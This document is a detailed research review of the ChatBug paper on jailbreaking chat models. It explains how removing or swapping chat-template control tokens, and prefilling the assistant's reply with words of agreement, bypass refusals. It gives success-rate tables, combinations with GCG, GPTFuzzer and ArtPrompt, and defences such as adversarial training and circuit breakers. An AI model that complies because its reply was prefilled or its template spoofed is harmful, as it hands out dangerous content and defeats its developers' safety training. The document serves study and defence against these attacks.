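# ChatBug: how changing a chat template can bypass a language model's refusals

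## Chat templates and the two attacks

ChatBug is a weakness in the language models behind chat assistants. Developers train these models on conversations in a fixed format, including the examples that teach them to refuse harmful requests. But users don't have to follow this format, and if they change it, a model that would normally refuse may comply. Jiang, Xu and colleagues named the weakness in *ChatBug* (2025) and studied two attacks that exploit it. In a format mismatch attack, the user removes the marks that structure the conversation or replaces them with another model's. In a message overflow attack, the user keeps the marks and writes the first words of the model's reply.

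### How text becomes a conversation

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. For any sequence of tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ the model computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. The software running the model picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation, until the model produces a stop token or the reply reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole continuation of $H$ tokens is the product of the single steps, here in the notation of Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*:

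$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

Each factor depends on all the tokens before it and is computed the same way whether the model, the user or the chat software supplied them.

A model trained only on large amounts of ordinary text continues a question as a document might, perhaps with an answer or perhaps with five more questions. Instruction tuning is further training on example conversations, which makes a helpful reply the likely continuation. For this training, the developer has to flatten each conversation into a single sequence and mark where the user's message stops and the reply starts. The chat template supplies these markers, which are called control tokens. Templates vary a good deal from model to model, as the software company Hugging Face notes in *Getting Started with Chat Templates for Text LLMs*.

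One widely known template is ChatML, short for Chat Markup Language, which OpenAI announced in 2023 in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*. Developers using the new interface sent a list of messages, each with a label for its author, and OpenAI's servers turned the list into one sequence of tokens. Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, a documentation page for the Azure cloud service, has a tiny example, in which the user's whole message is "Hello":

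| Token number | What it stands for | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 100264 | marker that opens a turn | $b$ |
| 882 | the word "user" | $r_1$ |
| 198 | a line break | (goes with $r_1$) |
| 9906 | the word "Hello" | $m$ |
| 100265 | marker that closes a turn | $e$ |
| 100264 | marker that opens a turn | $b$ |
| 78191 | the word "assistant" | $r_2$ |

The sequence ends after "assistant", and whatever comes next is the assistant turn, the part reserved for the model's reply. The model might produce a greeting and then token 100265. The software then stops generating and shows the greeting to the user. If the user writes again, the software adds the new message in the same format and runs the model on the whole sequence.

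Jiang and colleagues write a prompt with one user message as

$$x = \underbrace{b \oplus r_1 \oplus m \oplus e}_{\text{user turn}} \oplus \underbrace{b \oplus r_2}_{\text{start of assistant turn}}$$

where $\oplus$ joins pieces of the sequence end to end, $b$ begins a turn, $e$ ends one, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the role labels of user and assistant, and $m$ is the message. In ordinary use the person chatting supplies $m$ and the software supplies everything else.

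### Format mismatch

In a format mismatch attack the message stays the same, word for word, and the material around it changes:

$$x' = b' \oplus r_1' \oplus m \oplus e' \oplus b' \oplus r_2'$$

The primed symbols can be the control tokens of another model's template, or they can be empty. If all of them are empty, $x'$ is $m$, with nothing to mark it as part of a conversation.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that this affects refusals because many systems never check the format, and the altered sequence may lead the model to interpret the request differently. This leaves the mechanism somewhat unclear. Plausibly, the model learned to refuse in sequences with one particular format and does so less reliably in others. This would be a case of "mismatched generalization", in which safety training fails to cover inputs the model can otherwise handle. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024),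 in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, take the term from earlier work by Wei and colleagues.

As a first check, Jiang and colleagues took 50 harmful instructions and compared the probability of the desired harmful response with and without the control tokens. Deleting the tokens raised the probability by a factor of about $10^{10}$ on average, for response openings of one to ten tokens. Because this is a ratio, the resulting probability may still be tiny. A response with probability $10^{-20}$ under the normal template would still have only a one in ten billion chance after such an increase. A few extreme instructions can also dominate an average of ratios. The measurement shows that deleting the tokens tends to make harmful responses more likely, but finding out how often the attack works requires counting actual responses.

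### Message overflow and prefilling

Message overflow leaves the template intact and adds a string $s$ after it:

$$x' = x \oplus s$$

Because $x$ ends with $r_2$, the added string sits inside the assistant turn, where the model's first words would be, and the model continues from there.

Developers routinely do this for harmless reasons and call it prefilling. Suppose a program asks a model to extract a name and a telephone number from an email and needs the result as JSON, a data format whose objects begin with an opening brace. The model may begin with a polite sentence, which the program cannot parse. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide from the Claude 3.5 period, recommends starting the reply with the brace. Here $s$ is that single character, and its most probable continuation is the rest of a JSON object. For people who run models themselves,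 Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a setting for the same purpose. It removes the end-of-sequence tokens after the last message so that the model continues that message.

In the attack, $s$ is a few words of agreement with a harmful request. The product formula shows what the attacker gains. Let $t$ be the rest of the harmful response after its opening $s$. Then

$$p(s \oplus t \mid x) = p(s \mid x) \cdot p(t \mid x \oplus s)$$

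Refusal training makes $p(s \mid x)$, the chance that the model starts by agreeing, very small. If an attacker writes $s$ into the sequence, the model no longer has to generate it, and only $p(t \mid x \oplus s)$, the chance that the model continues with $t$, matters. If training did little to lower this second probability, the model no longer refuses.

Jiang and colleagues tested this too, supplying between zero and nine tokens of the opening and again averaging over 50 instructions. The desired response became more probable as they supplied more tokens. Some of that rise is guaranteed. If the supplied tokens are the beginning of the response being measured, each one removes a factor of at most one from the product of token probabilities, so the remainder cannot become less probable. The informative part is therefore the size of the rise, which spans many orders of magnitude.

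Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) had earlier compared different openings in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*. They had a second model without safety training write the openings, and tried them on 485 harmful requests. By one author's hand count, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model gave harmful content for 0.41% of the requests with no attack, 35.32% when the opening only expressed agreement, and 90.89% when the opening also included the first, unfinished sentence of the content. Their idea was that a model is unlikely to start refusing in the middle of a sentence that already complies. They noted that some of the answers counted as compliant were very general or possibly wrong.

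### Who can send such a sequence

Both formulas assume the attacker can write outside $m$. Anyone running an open-weight model can do this, because their own software assembles the template as text. For this reason, Andriushchenko and colleagues call prefilling "straightforward to implement" on such models. With a commercial service, it depends on the interface, and an appendix to the ChatBug paper compares what several services allowed in 2024.

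| Access in 2024 | Format mismatch | Message overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on one's own machine | possible | possible |
| GPT-3.5 through Azure's raw-text interface | possible | possible |
| Claude through Anthropic's interface | not possible | possible |
| GPT models through OpenAI's own interface | not possible | not possible |

OpenAI's models appear in two rows because OpenAI's interface accepted messages and built the template itself, while Azure let customers send GPT-3.5 the complete raw text, including control tokens. In 2024 Microsoft offered raw ChatML only as a preview, for a single version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that it planned to retire as early as August of that year, and GPT-4 was available only through the message interface. Microsoft retired that version of GPT-3.5 Turbo for standard use in February 2025. Claude's entry depends on the prefilling option, which Anthropic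 later removed from newer models.

Vega and colleagues had made the same distinction. A service that adds the template on its own server, and lets users fill in only the message, is protected from prefilling whether or not its model is open-weight. That protection doesn't extend to copies of the model that people run on their own computers.

The protection also depends on how the system handles control tokens that users type into a message. A tokenizer, the program that converts text into token numbers, can turn the written form of a control token into the actual token. A user with only a text box could then close their own turn, open the assistant's and start the reply. OpenAI knew of this problem early on. Its note on ChatML, which the GitHub user edwardzjl (2023) reposted as *openai's chat markup language*, describes the raw-text form as "unsafe" and compares the risk to SQL injection,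 in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The note's alternative keeps control tokens and message text as separate items, so that typed text isn't converted into control tokens. Microsoft likewise advised developers to stop end users from entering control tokens.

The comparison with SQL injection involves a different attacker, who is easy to confuse with the one in ChatBug. The ChatBug attacker sends the request and wants the harmful answer. In the other attack, usually called prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page or an email, an application feeds that text to a model on behalf of an innocent user, and the model follows the instructions. Control tokens can play a part in prompt injection too. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relays a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about applications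 processing text that happens to contain these tokens. Clean handling of control tokens helps against this third party, because the application's developer is on the user's side and controls the template. OpenAI hoped in its note that marking the source of each piece of text would "eventually solve injections". The marks don't protect against a person who assembles the whole sequence, since that person writes the marks.

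### What was new in the paper

Jiang and colleagues posted their first version on the preprint server arXiv in June 2024. They presented the work at Safe Generative AI, a workshop of the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference, and published it at AAAI-25, a general AI conference. They posted a revised preprint in January 2025. In the abstract of the first version, they "develop" the two attacks. In the workshop version, they changed the verb to "study" and added that several existing attacks succeed because of the ChatBug vulnerability. In the AAAI paper and the revised preprint, they name those attacks and say that message overflow unifies the work of Zou and colleagues, Vega and colleagues, and Andriushchenko and colleagues.

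The new verb is better because Vega and colleagues had published what is plainly message overflow six months before the first version, including the placement of the text after the assistant's label. Andriushchenko and colleagues followed in April 2024, with prefilling as one of several methods. Their summary of results covers fourteen models. They used prefilling on five, all versions of Claude, whose interface offered it. For the other nine, they left the template unchanged and relied on elaborate instructions inside the user's message, often with a suffix that they improved by trial and error, and on reusing a prompt that had worked on another model.

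Zou and colleagues do not fit the description at all. Their attacker controls only the user's message and appends a suffix $a$ to it, so the prompt is

$$x = b \oplus r_1 \oplus (m \oplus a) \oplus e \oplus b \oplus r_2$$

with every control token in its proper place. A search procedure repeatedly replaces tokens in $a$ so as to minimise $-\log p(s \mid x)$, where $s$ is again an opening that agrees to the request. The model itself then has to produce $s$. To calculate that probability the attacker does place $s$ after $r_2$ during the search, which may be why the two methods look alike on paper, but the finished attack contains no such text. Suffixes that Zou and colleagues found on open-weight models also drew harmful answers from the public interfaces of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, where they had no freedom to alter the template.

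Vega and colleagues draw the same contrast when they say that they drop Zou and colleagues' assumption of a fixed template. Jiang and colleagues also draw it elsewhere in their paper, where they class Zou and colleagues' attack among those that work through $m$ and can be combined with ChatBug for greater effect.

Zou and colleagues observed that a few words of agreement at the start of a reply put the model into "a kind of 'mode'" in which it goes on to comply, and both attacks exploit this tendency. But they produce that opening in different ways, so a model can block one attack and fail to block the other. According to *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (2024), some recent models, including Llama-3.1, can reject every attempt by the method of Zou and colleagues and remain "extremely vulnerable" to prefilling. In the terms used above, their training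 kept $p(s \mid x)$ low even under a hostile suffix, but did too little to lower $p(t \mid x \oplus s)$.

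## Attack experiments on eight models

### The probability of a chosen reply

The two probability measurements described earlier leave some questions open. The average factor of $10^{10}$ for deleting the control tokens covers very different cases, since Jiang and colleagues plot the individual instructions on a scale from $10^6$ to $10^{14}$. They don't name the model. They also label the scale as a ratio of token probabilities but describe the result as a ratio for the whole sequence, and the two can differ greatly. For example, if each of ten tokens became ten times more likely, the sequence would become $10^{10}$ times more likely.

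The second measurement concerns message overflow, and a small invented example helps in reading it. Suppose a harmful reply has three tokens. Under the normal template the model gives the first token a probability of 0.001, the second 0.5 once the first is in place, and the third 0.8 once both are. The whole reply then has probability

$$0.001 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.0004$$

If the attacker supplies the first token, the other two have a combined probability of $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, which is a thousand times higher. If the attacker supplies the first two, the last has probability 0.8.

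How steeply the probability rises depends on which tokens are improbable. A model that gave each of the three tokens a probability of about 0.074 would also produce the whole reply with probability 0.0004, but supplying the first token would raise this only about fourteenfold, to 0.0054. A steep rise at the start would therefore suggest that refusal training acts mainly on the first word or two.

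Jiang and colleagues plot their own probabilities on a scale from $10^{-22}$ to $10^{-1}$. They don't say whether they measured the whole remainder of the reply, which gets shorter as they supply more of it, or always the same number of further tokens. If they measured the remainder, as in the example, its probability would rise anyway, so only the size of the rise is informative. If they measured a fixed number of tokens, the rise itself would be a finding. Either way, the probabilities are for one exact wording, and a model can give a harmful answer in many others.

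### Requests, models and settings

The main experiment used AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions that Zou and colleagues had compiled to test their own attack. The themes include misinformation, discrimination and cybercrime, and each instruction comes with the first line of a compliant answer.

AdvBench has faults that limit what the results can show. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that over 45% of its instructions were near-identical to another and over 11% were almost exact copies. At a looser threshold, only about 11% were unique, against nearly 94% of an equally large sample of mathematics problems, so the 520 requests are far from being 520 independent trials. The wording is also unusually blunt, with phrases such as "without getting caught" that few people with bad intentions would type. When they reworded the instructions to remove such cues but keep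 the intent, the mean attack success rate on ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54%, which suggests that a model that refuses nearly all of AdvBench may be recognising its vocabulary.

Jiang and colleagues tested four small open-weight models and four commercial ones. The open-weight models were Vicuna, Mistral and Llama-2, with 7 billion parameters each, and Llama-3, with 8 billion. The commercial models were GPT-3.5, Google's Gemini Pro, and Anthropic's Claude-2.1 and Claude-3 Opus. The researchers first sent each model the plain request as a baseline, then tried up to six attack settings.

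The format mismatch attacks either removed the template or replaced it with ChatML or with Vicuna's template, which consists of little more than the words "USER" and "ASSISTANT", each followed by a colon. The message overflow attacks began the model's reply with a fixed three-word phrase of agreement, the first line that AdvBench supplies for the request, or an opening that a second, uncensored model had written for it. By default, the second model wrote five openings per request.

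The experiments use two measures of attack success. ASR-R compares each reply with a list of stock refusals and counts every reply without a match as harmful. ASR-M uses Llama Guard 2, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, to judge whether each reply is harmful. Each cell below gives ASR-R and then ASR-M, in per cent.

| Model | Direct request | No template | Vicuna template | ChatML | Fixed opening | Request-specific opening | Generated openings |
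|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5.6 / 3.7 | 90.6 / 40.4 | – | 52.3 / 37.9 | 98.5 / 89.4 | 90.4 / 88.5 | 98.8 / 95.2 |
| Mistral | 24.0 / 22.9 | 65.2 / 55.6 | 10.8 / 4.6 | 12.9 / 9.0 | 89.8 / 83.8 | 64.0 / 53.9 | 96.2 / 90.4 |
| Llama-2 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 12.7 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 5.6 / 3.3 | 46.0 / 36.4 | 32.5 / 20.8 | 51.0 / 31.3 |
| Llama-3 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 65.4 / 50.0 | 1.2 / 1.5 | 1.3 / 0.2 | 92.1 / 84.2 | 98.3 / 93.5 | 100.0 / 94.1 |
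| GPT-3.5 | 9.6 / 6.3 | 86.5 / 76.9 | 86.2 / 77.7 | – | 51.7 / 51.0 | 30.2 / 58.1 | 65.2 / 66.0 |
| Gemini | 10.2 / 2.1 | – | – | – | 70.2 / 83.5 | 69.2 / 83.1 | 95.0 / 91.0 |
| Claude-2.1 | 0.2 / 0.0 | – | – | – | 33.5 / 8.5 | 86.9 / 83.1 | 90.6 / 80.0 |
| Claude-3 | 0.4 / 0.0 | – | – | – | 56.0 / 24.2 | 22.5 / 11.0 | 68.3 / 48.1 |

The dashes for Gemini and Claude mean that their interfaces did not permit format mismatch, so the evidence for that attack comes from five of the eight models. Jiang and colleagues left out Vicuna's template on Vicuna because it is not a mismatch there, and presumably left out ChatML on GPT-3.5 for the same reason.

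Each reply changes a rate by about 0.2 percentage points. If the 520 requests were independent, a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about four points either way. Some of the requests are near-duplicates, so the real margin is wider. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but many of the differences are larger.

### A reply can be neither a refusal nor harmful

Vicuna without its template scores 90.6% by ASR-R and 40.4% by ASR-M. About 471 replies contained no known refusal, and Llama Guard 2 classified about 210 replies as harmful, so at least 261 contained no known refusal but were not classified as harmful. Jiang and colleagues don't describe these replies. Some may have been rambling or off topic, since a model given an instruction without a chat template may continue it as if it were part of a document.

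Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls the absence of a refusal phrase "only a weak proxy for actual compliance". One of the collections Mu used contains 330 replies that GPT-4o mini gave under eight other attacks. None of the replies is a refusal, but human labelers judged only 73 (22%) to be successful attacks. Counting non-refusals would have given a success rate at or near 100%.

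*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared both kinds of counting with the majority vote of three experts on 300 examples. Matching refusal phrases agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time and flagged 64.2% of the harmless examples as harmful. Llama Guard 2 agreed 87.7% of the time, flagged 13.2% of the harmless examples and missed 10.9% of the harmful ones. The test was difficult for phrase matching because 100 of the 300 examples were harmless ones chosen to resemble harmful ones, and a normal answer to a harmless question contains no refusal. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) reported about 80% agreement and a 23% false positive rate for phrase matching on a different sample.

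ASR-M is clearly the better measure of the two, but those error rates are not a sound basis for correcting the table. Llama Guard 2 flagged none of four models' replies to direct requests, so its false positive rate on plain refusals must be close to zero. The rate may be much higher on the odd, half-compliant text that attacks produce.

In several cells, ASR-M is higher than ASR-R. GPT-3.5 with a request-specific opening scores 30.2% by ASR-R and 58.1% by ASR-M, so Llama Guard 2 judged at least 145 replies harmful although they contained a stock refusal. Phrase matching misses a real success if the model supplies what was asked but adds an apology. The judge can also be wrong. According to *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, Llama Guard "marks many harmless answers as unsafe". Jiang and colleagues also don't say whether the judge saw the attacker's opening along with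 the model's continuation. A request-specific opening repeats the harmful request as a promise, which could lead the judge to mark the reply harmful even if the model then refuses.

### Removing the template and replacing it

Measured by ASR-M, Llama-3 complied with none of the direct requests, but with half of them when its template was removed. When ChatML replaced its template, the rate was 0.2%, or one reply out of 520. Even Vicuna's template, which uses two plain-text labels, kept the rate to 1.5%. Llama-2's rate was also highest without a template, at 12.7%, compared with 3.3% with ChatML and zero with Vicuna's template.

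Surprisingly, Mistral refused more often under the wrong template than under its own. It complied with 22.9% of direct requests under its own template, but only 9.0% under ChatML and 4.6% under Vicuna's. Jiang and colleagues don't discuss this or report the obvious check of whether Mistral also became less willing or able to answer harmless requests.

Jiang and colleagues remark on the low rates for substituted templates in general, and conclude that the safety training is "transferable" from one template to another. This seems right for Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral. In the first version of the paper, they inferred from this transferability that "the attack surface of ChatBug extends across all eight victim LLMs", which doesn't follow, since refusals that survive a change of template make the attack less useful. The AAAI paper omits that sentence.

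In the other two models, a substituted template worked about as well as no template. Vicuna's rate under ChatML was 37.9%, nearly as high as with no template, and GPT-3.5's under Vicuna's template was 77.7%, slightly higher than with none. Only three of the five models mostly kept refusing under a substituted template, which is weak evidence about how other models would behave.

An appendix to the preprint illustrates format mismatch with an example in which Llama-3 complies with a prompt in ChatML format. This combination succeeded once in 520 attempts. The example was probably meant as a sketch of the idea, but a reader who sees only the illustration will get the wrong impression of which kind of mismatch works. Deleting the template would have been a fair example.

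The results might depend on how each model's tokenizer splits an unfamiliar template. The tokenizers of all four open-weight models break each ChatML marker into several ordinary tokens instead of treating it as a single control token, so the models see text that merely resembles markup. Jiang and colleagues point out that Vicuna, built on Llama-2's base model, has the same vocabulary as Llama-2 but responds very differently to ChatML (37.9% against 3.3%). They conclude that vocabulary cannot explain the results and that the weakness comes from the templates. The comparison shows that the same tokens can lead to different behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the templates are the cause, because the two models also had different safety training. Llama-2 refused more than Vicuna under every setting in the table, including those that didn't involve an unfamiliar template.

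### Which opening works depends on the model

Message overflow succeeded to some degree on all eight models. The fixed phrase alone raised Llama-3's ASR-M from zero on direct requests to 84.2%. Claude-3 reached 24.2% and Claude-2.1 reached 8.5%.

The request-specific opening raised Claude-2.1's attack success rate to 83.1%, though the model had looked quite robust with the previous opening. The same change lowered the rate from 24.2% to 11.0% for Claude-3, from 83.8% to 53.9% for Mistral, and from 36.4% to 20.8% for Llama-2. Testing a model with only one opening therefore seems a poor way to measure its vulnerability.

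This is consistent with the earlier measurement, in which more supplied tokens meant a higher probability. The chain rule applies to one particular reply, while the attack success rate adds up all the harmful replies a model might give. That total need not rise when the opening gets longer, even if the request-specific opening begins with the words of the fixed phrase, as it does in the example Jiang and colleagues give. After three words of agreement, the reply can still continue in many ways, perhaps with something vague that Llama Guard 2 nonetheless flags. After a line that names the harmful task, the model may be more likely to stop and refuse. That last part is a guess, though it would explain the lower success rates on Mistral, Llama-2 and Claude-3.

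The openings written by the uncensored model gave the highest ASR-R of the three overflow settings on every model, and the highest ASR-M on six of the eight. There is a catch in reading these figures. The attacker had five openings for each request, and Jiang and colleagues don't state whether a request counts as a success when any one of the five works. If it does, the comparison with the other settings is lopsided. An attack that works 20% of the time on each attempt works at least once in five independent attempts 67% of the time:

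$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^5 \approx 0.67$$

Claude-3's 48.1% could come from a success rate of about 12% per attempt, close to the 11.0% it scored with a single request-specific opening. Attempts on the same request are not independent, so the advantage of repeated attempts would be smaller than this calculation suggests, but could still be large.

In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues raise the number of "shots" from 5 to 100 and report that the success rate increases monotonically. This fits best-of-five counting, because a count that accepts any success among the attempts can never fall as attempts are added. However, they describe the shots as something they prompt the uncensored model with, which could instead mean the examples it sees before writing an opening. Zou and colleagues had been more open about this issue in their own experiments, listing the rate for "at least one suffix works" in a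 separate row. GPT-3.5 scored 86.6% on that measure, against 47.4% for their best single suffix.

### Combining ChatBug with other attacks

The attacks described so far did not change the user's request. Jiang and colleagues also combined them with three existing methods that do, and tested the combinations on Llama-2, the most resistant of the open-weight models. GCG, by Zou and colleagues, searches for a suffix to add to the request. GPTFuzzer automatically generates variations on known attack prompts. ArtPrompt, which shares some authors with ChatBug, replaces words likely to trigger a refusal with pictures of those words made from text characters. The table below gives ASR-R and ASR-M in per cent, and its first row repeats the Llama-2 results from the main experiment for comparison.

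| Method on Llama-2 | Normal template | No template | Fixed opening | Request-specific opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.4 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 12.7 | 46.0 / 36.4 | 32.5 / 20.8 |
| GCG | 41.5 / 32.9 | 55.4 / 51.2 | 78.7 / 68.3 | 76.9 / 68.3 |
| GPTFuzzer | 9.0 / 7.3 | 99.2 / 83.3 | 34.4 / 24.0 | 32.1 / 41.7 |
| ArtPrompt | 73.1 / 5.8 | 100.0 / 94.0 | 100.0 / 15.8 | 61.5 / 67.7 |

Llama-2 resisted format mismatch relatively well in the main experiment, but not when template removal was combined with another attack. Removing the template had a 12.7% success rate by itself and GPTFuzzer had 7.3%, but together they reached 83.3%. Adding template removal to ArtPrompt raised its success rate from 5.8% to 94.0%.

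Jiang and colleagues write that ChatBug significantly increases the success of all three methods. That holds for all nine combinations by ASR-M and for eight by ASR-R. The exception is ArtPrompt with a request-specific opening, where ASR-R dropped from 73.1% to 61.5% while ASR-M rose from 5.8% to 67.7%. More replies contained a refusal phrase, but far more were also judged harmful. With ArtPrompt alone, Llama-2 seldom refused the disguised requests, but it also seldom gave a harmful answer, perhaps because it couldn't read the pictures. An opening that states the task in ordinary words would remove that difficulty, but it would also make the request easier to recognize and refuse.

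The paper always compares a combined attack with the other method alone. Adding a second method to ChatBug sometimes lowered the success rate. The fixed opening scored 36.4% by ASR-M on plain requests, but 24.0% with GPTFuzzer and 15.8% with ArtPrompt.

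## Defence experiments and the cost in helpfulness

Vicuna had the highest average attack success rate of the open-weight models, so Jiang and colleagues used it to test three defences. They measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations in which another language model marks each reply from 1 to 10.

### Three defences on Vicuna

Self-Reminder adds text to the prompt that instructs the model to be responsible, once at the start of the conversation and again after the user's message.

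SafeDecoding changes how the model chooses tokens. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests, also computes a probability for each possible next token. SafeDecoding then moves each original probability in the direction of the copy's by three times the gap between them. It does this only for the first two generated tokens under the default settings, which Jiang and colleagues kept.

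Adversarial training changes the model itself. Jiang and colleagues applied format mismatch and message overflow to 60% of the AdvBench requests and trained Vicuna to answer them with a predefined refusal. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. One run lasted 5 epochs (passes through the training data) and another lasted 20.

The attack columns below give ASR-M in per cent.

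| Defence | Direct request | No template | ChatML | Fixed opening | Request-specific opening | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 40.4 | 37.9 | 89.4 | 88.5 | 6.28 |
| Self-Reminder | 5.8 | 16.3 | 2.7 | 63.3 | 86.2 | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding | 0.0 | 55.0 | 3.3 | 90.0 | 83.7 | 5.93 |
| Adversarial training, 5 epochs | 0.0 | 2.6 | 33.3 | 23.1 | 30.8 | 6.15 |
| Adversarial training, 20 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 6.02 |

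Self-Reminder and SafeDecoding almost stopped the ChatML substitution, but message overflow still worked most of the time against both. Message overflow probably gets past SafeDecoding because the attacker writes the start of the reply, agreeing to the request, and the two tokens SafeDecoding steers come after that. The attack that deletes the template succeeded more often with SafeDecoding than without it, and Jiang and colleagues don't explain why.

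Both of these defences also work outside the model's parameters, so people who run Vicuna on their own computers can avoid them by leaving out the reminder and picking tokens in the usual way. Adversarial training instead puts the protection in the parameters they download.

Twenty epochs of adversarial training stopped nearly every attack in the table. The results after five epochs were less consistent, and the ChatML attack still worked almost as often as on the undefended model. The 30.8% success rate for request-specific openings may be too high. ASR-R was only 5.1% for the same attack, so most of the replies that Llama Guard 2 classified as harmful contained a stock refusal. As in the main experiment, it may have classified them as harmful because of the attacker's opening.

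Jiang and colleagues write that they kept 40% of AdvBench for testing, which would be 208 requests, but their rates don't fit that number. For example, they report an ASR-R of 1.3% for direct requests after five epochs, and no whole number of replies out of 208 rounds to 1.3%. All the adversarial training rates do fit 156 requests, or 30% of AdvBench. If 156 is the real number, 1.9% is three replies, and a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

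The test was also fairly easy. Training and testing used the same two types of attack, and AdvBench has so many near-duplicates that many test requests probably had a close copy in the training set. Openings written by an uncensored model had worked on Vicuna 95.2% of the time, but the defence experiments did not include them.

### A cost that shrank between versions

In the first version of the paper, undefended Vicuna scored 6.70 on MT-Bench, and 20 epochs of adversarial training lowered the score by 0.68 points. The revised version gives the undefended score as 6.28 and leaves all the defended scores unchanged. The drop therefore shrinks from 0.68 to 0.26 points for adversarial training, from 0.63 to 0.21 for Self-Reminder, and from 0.77 to 0.35 for SafeDecoding.

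Jiang and colleagues give no reason for the new number. They removed the phrase "sharp drop" but still call the loss significant. They had described 6.70 as comparable to Llama-2-70b-chat's score, a model ten times the size of Vicuna, and in the revision they describe 6.28 the same way.

The size of the remaining trade-off depends on why the undefended model's score changed from 6.70 to 6.28. If 6.70 was a mistake and 6.28 comes from the same judge and settings as the other scores, the defended model did slightly worse. If only the undefended model was re-scored under new conditions, the remaining difference means very little.

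Even at face value, 0.26 points is a small loss, and it could come from refusing a few harmless questions or from slightly worse answers throughout. MT-Bench averages 160 marks, so five replies falling from 9 to 1 would lower the score by 0.25. Jiang and colleagues report no error bars, and they didn't test how often the trained model refuses harmless requests. The missing test is the more serious omission, because training only on harmful requests and a stock refusal seems likely to make a model refuse too much.

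An appendix to the revised preprint includes runs with ordinary examples mixed into the training data. One scored 6.36 on MT-Bench, slightly above the undefended model, but the ChatML attack still worked 33.3% of the time and the fixed opening 17.3%. Other runs scored 5.37 and 5.26, well below the run without ordinary examples. These results are hard to interpret because the text is inconsistent about whether "80%" is the share of ordinary or of adversarial examples. But the runs' scores differ by up to 1.1 points, about four times the drop in the main experiment, so details of the training data can evidently matter more than the effect the experiment was meant to measure.

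### Training beyond the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, use the term "shallow safety alignment" for refusal training that changes little beyond the start of a reply. They compared how chat models and their base models predicted each token in a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed far more at the first few tokens than at later ones.

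Researchers have also used prefilling to produce refusals. The base model of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of their requests. When they began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by making a few opening words of refusal more likely.

Qi and colleagues think the usual training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example answers don't begin to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through a sentence. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model generates itself, so a model that reliably opens with a refusal rarely produces the bad openings it would need in order to learn to recover from them.

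They therefore wrote the missing examples. Each one has a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and then, quite abruptly, a refusal $r$. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B's chat model to minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(r \mid x \oplus h_{\le k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(y' \mid x')\right]$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$. The first term rewards refusing after a bad start. Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was anywhere from 1 to 100. In the second term, $x'$ is an ordinary request and $y'$ is the answer the model gave before the extra training, so this term discourages changes to normal behaviour. The mixed-data runs on Vicuna had a similar aim, but the quality of their ordinary answers is unclear.

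With only 256 harmful examples, this training cut the success rate of five-token openings from 42.1% to 2.8%, and of forty-token openings from 57.0% to 4.5%. The standard deviations over three runs were below one percentage point. Helpfulness fell a little, from a 51.8% win rate to 49.5% on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

The protection has limits. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested a version of Gemma-2 trained by this method, using harmful openings of 500 tokens. It refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. Without this training, the model refused at most 1.3% of the time, but many attacks still succeeded against the trained version. The training was also easy to undo. After 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions, refusals after a 100-token opening dropped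 from 90% to 10%. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further in this way, and may remove the protection without meaning to.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes a method that changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each prediction. Training pushes the activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to the original ones, while keeping the activations on ordinary conversations close to what they were. If the model then starts a harmful answer, it tends to become incoherent or refuse.

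In tests on Mistral, the success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 95.0% to 4.9%, while the MT-Bench score fell only from 7.60 to 7.53. On Llama-3, the success rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3% and the MT-Bench score from 8.05 to 8.00. These results count against any general claim that resistance to message overflow requires a large loss of helpfulness. However, the MT-Bench scores did not capture a rise in Llama-3's refusals of harmless requests, from 2.2% to 6.2% on a sample from real users.

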